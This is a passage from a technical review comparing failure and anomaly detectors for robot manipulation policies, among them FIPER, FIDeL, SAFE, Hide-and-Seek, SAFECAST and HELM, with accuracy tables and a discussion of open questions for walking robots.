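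Both scores are summed over a sliding window of recent steps, because policies can often handle a brief disturbance. Römer and colleagues calibrated the detectors on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. The first number in each cell is the share of failures caught, and the second is the share of successes that passed without an alarm:

| Task | PCA-kmeans | Flow score | RND alone | FIPER |
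|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 93% / 20% | 57% / 77% | 92% / 26% | 75% / 57% |
| Stacking blocks | 100% / 51% | 48% / 90% | 98% / 42% | 84% / 62% |
| Pushing a T-shape | 100% / 17% | 17% / 93% | 80% / 31% | 98% / 44% |
| Folding a rope (real) | 100% / 30% | 54% / 76% | 77% / 67% | 100% / 70% |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 100% / 0% | 100% / 83% | 98% / 61% | 100% / 93% |
| Average | 99% / 24% | 55% / 84% | 89% / 45% | 92% / 65% |

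PCA-kmeans had the best balanced accuracy on stacking, at 75%, compared with 73% for FIPER. Of about 464 failures, it caught roughly 74 more than FIPER did, and it warned earlier. It also raised about 37 more false alarms across roughly 336 successes. For an arm that handles fragile objects, the extra false alarms could be worth accepting.

On sorting, the same detector gave roughly 208 false alarms and 130 correct ones. With the chair, it raised an alarm at the start of every run, so its alarms didn't help predict which runs would fail. It caught almost every failure in all five tasks, but mostly because it raised an alarm at any change in the scene.

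These figures partly reflect how Römer and colleagues chose the settings. For each detector, they used the window and threshold type that scored best across the test tasks on a measure that rewards early alarms, which favours sensitive settings. PCA-kmeans and FIPER both ended up with a simple threshold that has no conformal guarantee, while the flow score and RND used a stricter one. The two real tasks had only 20 test runs each.

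Requiring both signs reduced false alarms. With the same type of threshold, raising an alarm on either sign caught every failure, but only 5% of successful runs had no false alarm. With entropy alone, 56% of successful runs had no false alarm, and the detector caught as many failures as FIPER on average. Adding the novelty test therefore removed false alarms without reducing the average number of failures caught.

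This can make FIPER less cautious, because an unfamiliar image can't trigger an alarm if the policy's entropy is low. The diffusion policy described earlier kept repeating one or two grasps when a picture of a cat replaced one camera view. Its entropy was probably low, so FIPER might not have raised an alarm.

### Benign novelty and familiar-looking failure

Any score that measures only distance from the training data can raise a false alarm when the robot succeeds in an unfamiliar situation, and can miss a failure when the observations resemble the training data. If a harmless fly on the table scores 5 and a slightly crooked grasp that leads to failure scores 3, any threshold low enough to flag the grasp will also flag the fly.

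In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) measured how common benign novelty is. They ran OpenVLA 1,400 times on simulated tasks with changes to the camera angle, lighting, background, layout, instruction, image noise or starting position. The arm succeeded in 751 runs and failed in 649. A perfect novelty detector would have flagged all 1,400 runs, so 54% of its alarms would have been false.

They therefore use separate models for the two questions. The first detects whether the initial image and instruction are unfamiliar and classifies the type of change. The second estimates the risk of failure from that type, the arm's movements so far and OpenVLA's internal features. Predicting failure was harder than detecting unfamiliar inputs. The first model had an AUROC of 0.945, while the second reached 0.850 after 60 actions, or 0.791 without the internal features.

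The system gives no risk estimate when the first model classifies an input as familiar, so it misses failures on inputs that look familiar. It missed 39% of the changed layouts this way. Both models were trained on the same seven types of change that appeared in the test, so the results don't show how they would handle other types of change.

Some failures look normal until late in the run. In Römer and colleagues' rope task, turning the rope around its own axis changed how it bent but barely changed the first image. The problem became visible only when the arm put down one end and the rope sprang back. Other failures may never look unusual in a single image, such as when an arm presses the right buttons in the wrong order.

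### Filtering harmless anomalies from a memory

FIDeL, the system in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026), uses a sensitive memory-based alarm but checks each alarm before stopping the robot. It divides every image from the demonstrations into patches and stores the mean and standard deviation of the image features for each patch and time step. This summary needs less memory than the full set of demonstrations.

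During operation, FIDeL looks for the cheapest way to match the patches of the current image with the stored ones:

score = the minimum, over time steps t and matchings γ, of Σ γ(p, q) · d(p, q).

Here d(p, q) is the distance between stored patch p and current patch q, in units of the stored standard deviation, and γ(p, q) is how much of one patch the method assigns to the other. If an image has two patches and their contents swap places, comparing each patch with the one stored in the same position might give an average distance of 4, while the matching with the smallest average distance gives 0.5.

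FIDeL's matching tolerates small shifts, and its search over time steps tolerates a robot that works faster or slower than the demonstrators. FIPER's time-varying threshold does not tolerate such differences in timing, so a grasp that succeeds on the second attempt can look abnormal just because it is late. But FIDeL's tolerance can make it miss an object in the wrong place or a step in the wrong order, as Rolland and colleagues acknowledge.

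An alarm goes off when enough patches exceed their own conformal thresholds. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, then receives a description of the task, the current image, a matching image from a demonstration, and a map of the suspicious patches. It classifies the anomaly as harmless or a threat to the task. Stray screws on the work surface or a person walking past in the background should not stop the arm, but a dropped soldering iron should.

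Before filtering, FIDeL's memory detected anomalies better than the flow score. Its AUROC was 0.705, compared with 0.652 for the flow score, on BotFails, a set of ten real tasks that people performed by remote control. On a soldering task performed by a learned policy, it was 0.867, compared with 0.826. Rolland and colleagues note that flow models often assign higher likelihood to anomalous images than to normal ones. These results show that learned density scores do not always beat stored examples.

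When the researchers counted harmless anomalies in the soldering task as normal, the share of normal moments that passed without an alarm fell by 23 percentage points. With the language model as a filter, FIDeL caught 85.8% of failure moments and raised no alarm for 74.8% of the others.

The filter also wrongly dismissed a few real failures. It can only cancel alarms, so it can't catch a failure the memory missed. It is slow too, which matters most in an unfamiliar place, where the memory will send it the most alarms.

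### Learning from recorded failures

*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector trained on both failed and successful runs. It uses a VLA model's internal features to estimate whether the current run will fail. The idea came from a plot of these features, in which failed runs from different tasks clustered in the same region. A detector that recognises this region could work on tasks absent from its training data, whereas a novelty test might flag every new task as a failure.

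The main version, SAFE-MLP, scores each moment of a run between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores. Training raises the sum for failed runs and lowers it for successful ones. This training requires only the final outcome of each run, not when something went wrong.

The paper compares this detector with a memory of both successes and failures, whose score is

score = (distance to nearby stored successes) − (distance to nearby stored failures).

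Like the drone's combined score, it does not reliably rise where data is missing. The flow and RND detectors in this comparison also use failures. Each consists of one model trained on successes and one trained on failures, and the score is the difference between the two. The table gives the average AUROC over four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark:

| Detector | Tasks used in training | Unseen tasks |
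|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 0.644 | 0.584 |
| RND | 0.746 | 0.660 |
| Flow score | 0.797 | 0.710 |
| Nearest neighbours (cosine distance) | 0.813 | 0.739 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.814 | 0.780 |

On the training tasks, the nearest-neighbour memory performed as well as the trained detector, SAFE-MLP. On unseen tasks, its performance fell by 0.074, compared with 0.034 for SAFE-MLP. The memory also did much better than PCA-kmeans on the same features, so the poor results of cluster centres in other comparisons don't show that individual stored examples would do equally badly.

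A cumulative score that never decreases could partly reflect how long a run lasts, because failed runs often continue until time runs out. Römer and colleagues found that other cumulative scores caught failures late, and mainly because the failed runs lasted longer. Run length is unlikely to explain all of SAFE's advantage, since a recurrent version that does not add up its outputs reached 0.770 on unseen tasks.

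*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that SAFE treats a whole run as a failure even if the arm picks up a carrot correctly and fails only when putting it down. One part of the paper's training loss pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful run by a set margin. Another part finds the sharpest rise in score within each failed run and pushes the average score after the rise above the average before it.

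They compared the detectors on unseen tasks, in simulation and on a real xArm 6. These are the balanced accuracies, for which guessing gives 50%:

| Policy and tasks | Nearest neighbours | RND | Flow score | SAFE-MLP | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 63.9% | 50.9% | 54.5% | 77.5% | 83.4% |
| π₀, LIBERO | 62.3% | 52.0% | 68.1% | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| π₀.₅, VLABench | 70.4% | 55.1% | 67.4% | 64.1% | 71.3% |
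| π₀.₅, real cubes | 65.8% | 54.7% | 66.0% | 79.7% | 91.4% |
| π₀.₅, real kitchen | 64.4% | 61.5% | 83.7% | 87.8% | 97.2% |

Park and colleagues' detector did best in all five tests, but on VLABench the nearest-neighbour memory came within one percentage point of it and beat SAFE-MLP. No score based on stored examples or novelty beat the others of its kind in every test. RND was barely better than guessing in most of these tests, although it had been one of the two best scores in FAIL-Detect. The FAIL-Detect tests used a separate policy and detector for each task, whereas in these tests one detector had to cover several tasks, including new ones.

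### When the conditions change

A detector trained on failures can still become unreliable if conditions change. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) prepare SAFE for this by adding altered runs to its training and calibration data. They place extra objects in the scene or reword the instruction, then run the policy again to see whether it succeeds. They test it with unfamiliar objects, clutter, new lighting and new tasks.

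The performance measure is the area under a curve of failures caught against false alarms as the conformal error rate varies. A detector that always raises an alarm scores 0 on this measure, so the scores are not comparable with the AUROCs above. The altered runs raised the score from 0.594 to 0.801 for OpenVLA in simulation and from 0.550 to 0.666 for π₀-FAST on a real arm.

On a real arm with π₀, Rajaprakash and colleagues' method raised the detector's score only from 0.263 to 0.381. It raised the F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54, but an alarm that was always on had a higher F1 score, 0.73, because most of the runs failed.

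Mahato and Ren's monitor for OpenVLA scored much lower when only the type of image change differed from its training data. The monitor is a probe, a linear classifier that takes one layer of the network's internal features as input. Its AUROC was 0.972 on images with a black rectangle, as in its training data, but 0.689 on images shifted sideways or vertically. The probe still ranked dangerous moments better than chance on the shifted images, so it had learned more than how to recognise the rectangle.

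Even 0.972 probably overstates how well the probe would do on new runs. The training and test runs shared tasks, starting positions and a random seed, so the probe could have learned features of those particular situations. The choice of layer also mattered, as a probe trained the same way on another layer reached 0.801.

### A memory of the current task

A detector can recognise some familiar-looking failures only from what the robot has already done. *HELM* (Zeng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an arm that puts a mug in a cabinet, forgets this 35 steps later and tries to put it there again. Reaching for the cabinet is a normal movement, and is a mistake here only because the mug is already inside.

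HELM saves key images during each run, along with the current subgoal and whether the arm has completed it. Before each action, a network called the state verifier estimates the probability of failure within the next five steps. Its inputs are the current image, the proposed action, the subgoal and the most similar saved image. If the estimate exceeds 65%, the arm returns to an earlier state and tries again.

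Without the saved image, the verifier's AUROC fell from 0.847 to 0.791. This comparison tests whether context helps the verifier, not whether it is more cautious far from the training data. The memory contains the history of the current task but no count of similar training examples. In an unfamiliar kitchen, it could help the verifier work out which steps are complete, but nothing would raise the estimated risk just because the kitchen is new.

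Zeng and colleagues also let their failure predictor, a verifier, change what the robot did, which most of these comparisons did not. On long simulated tasks, OpenVLA succeeded in 58.4% of runs alone and 81.5% with the whole system. Removing the verifier lowered success to 73.1%, so its warnings prevented failures. A verifier without the saved image kept most of that benefit (79.2%), though the rest of the system could still use the memory in this test.

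HELM has not yet run on a real arm, where going back to an earlier state may be impossible. In simulation, a version that continued from the current state instead of going back succeeded in 76.3% of runs.

### What remains untested on walking robots

None of these studies compares stored examples with learned scores as predictors of a walking robot's falls. The closest is Mittag and colleagues' test of 15 detectors, which measured whether the detectors detected disturbances, not whether they predicted falls.

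Römer and colleagues expect FIPER to work for walking if engineers can define failure clearly and convert the robot's actions into positions in space. They suggest measuring the entropy of each foot's planned positions, but a policy that outputs only one set of joint targets doesn't produce multiple plans to compare. Time-varying thresholds would also need a new reference point, because continuous walking has no fixed start and end. It might work to match each moment to the same phase of a step, much as FIDeL matches moments in a demonstration, but none of these studies tried it.

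It is also unclear whether these detectors would warn a walking robot in time. An arm can often stop in place, so many arm detectors can use more evidence before raising an alarm. Zhu and colleagues' figure of 0.850 comes after 60 actions. FIPER's best windows covered 25 and 50 planning steps. If a walking robot planned every four actions and took 50 actions per second, 25 planning steps would last two seconds, longer than many falls. In Römer and colleagues' tests, shorter windows gave faster warnings but more false alarms.

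Different inputs could also change the ranking. Most of these detectors use features from a camera-based policy that has learned to handle many scenes. A walking controller that senses only its joints and tilt has far fewer inputs, so stored examples might cover their range more densely than they cover the range of possible images.
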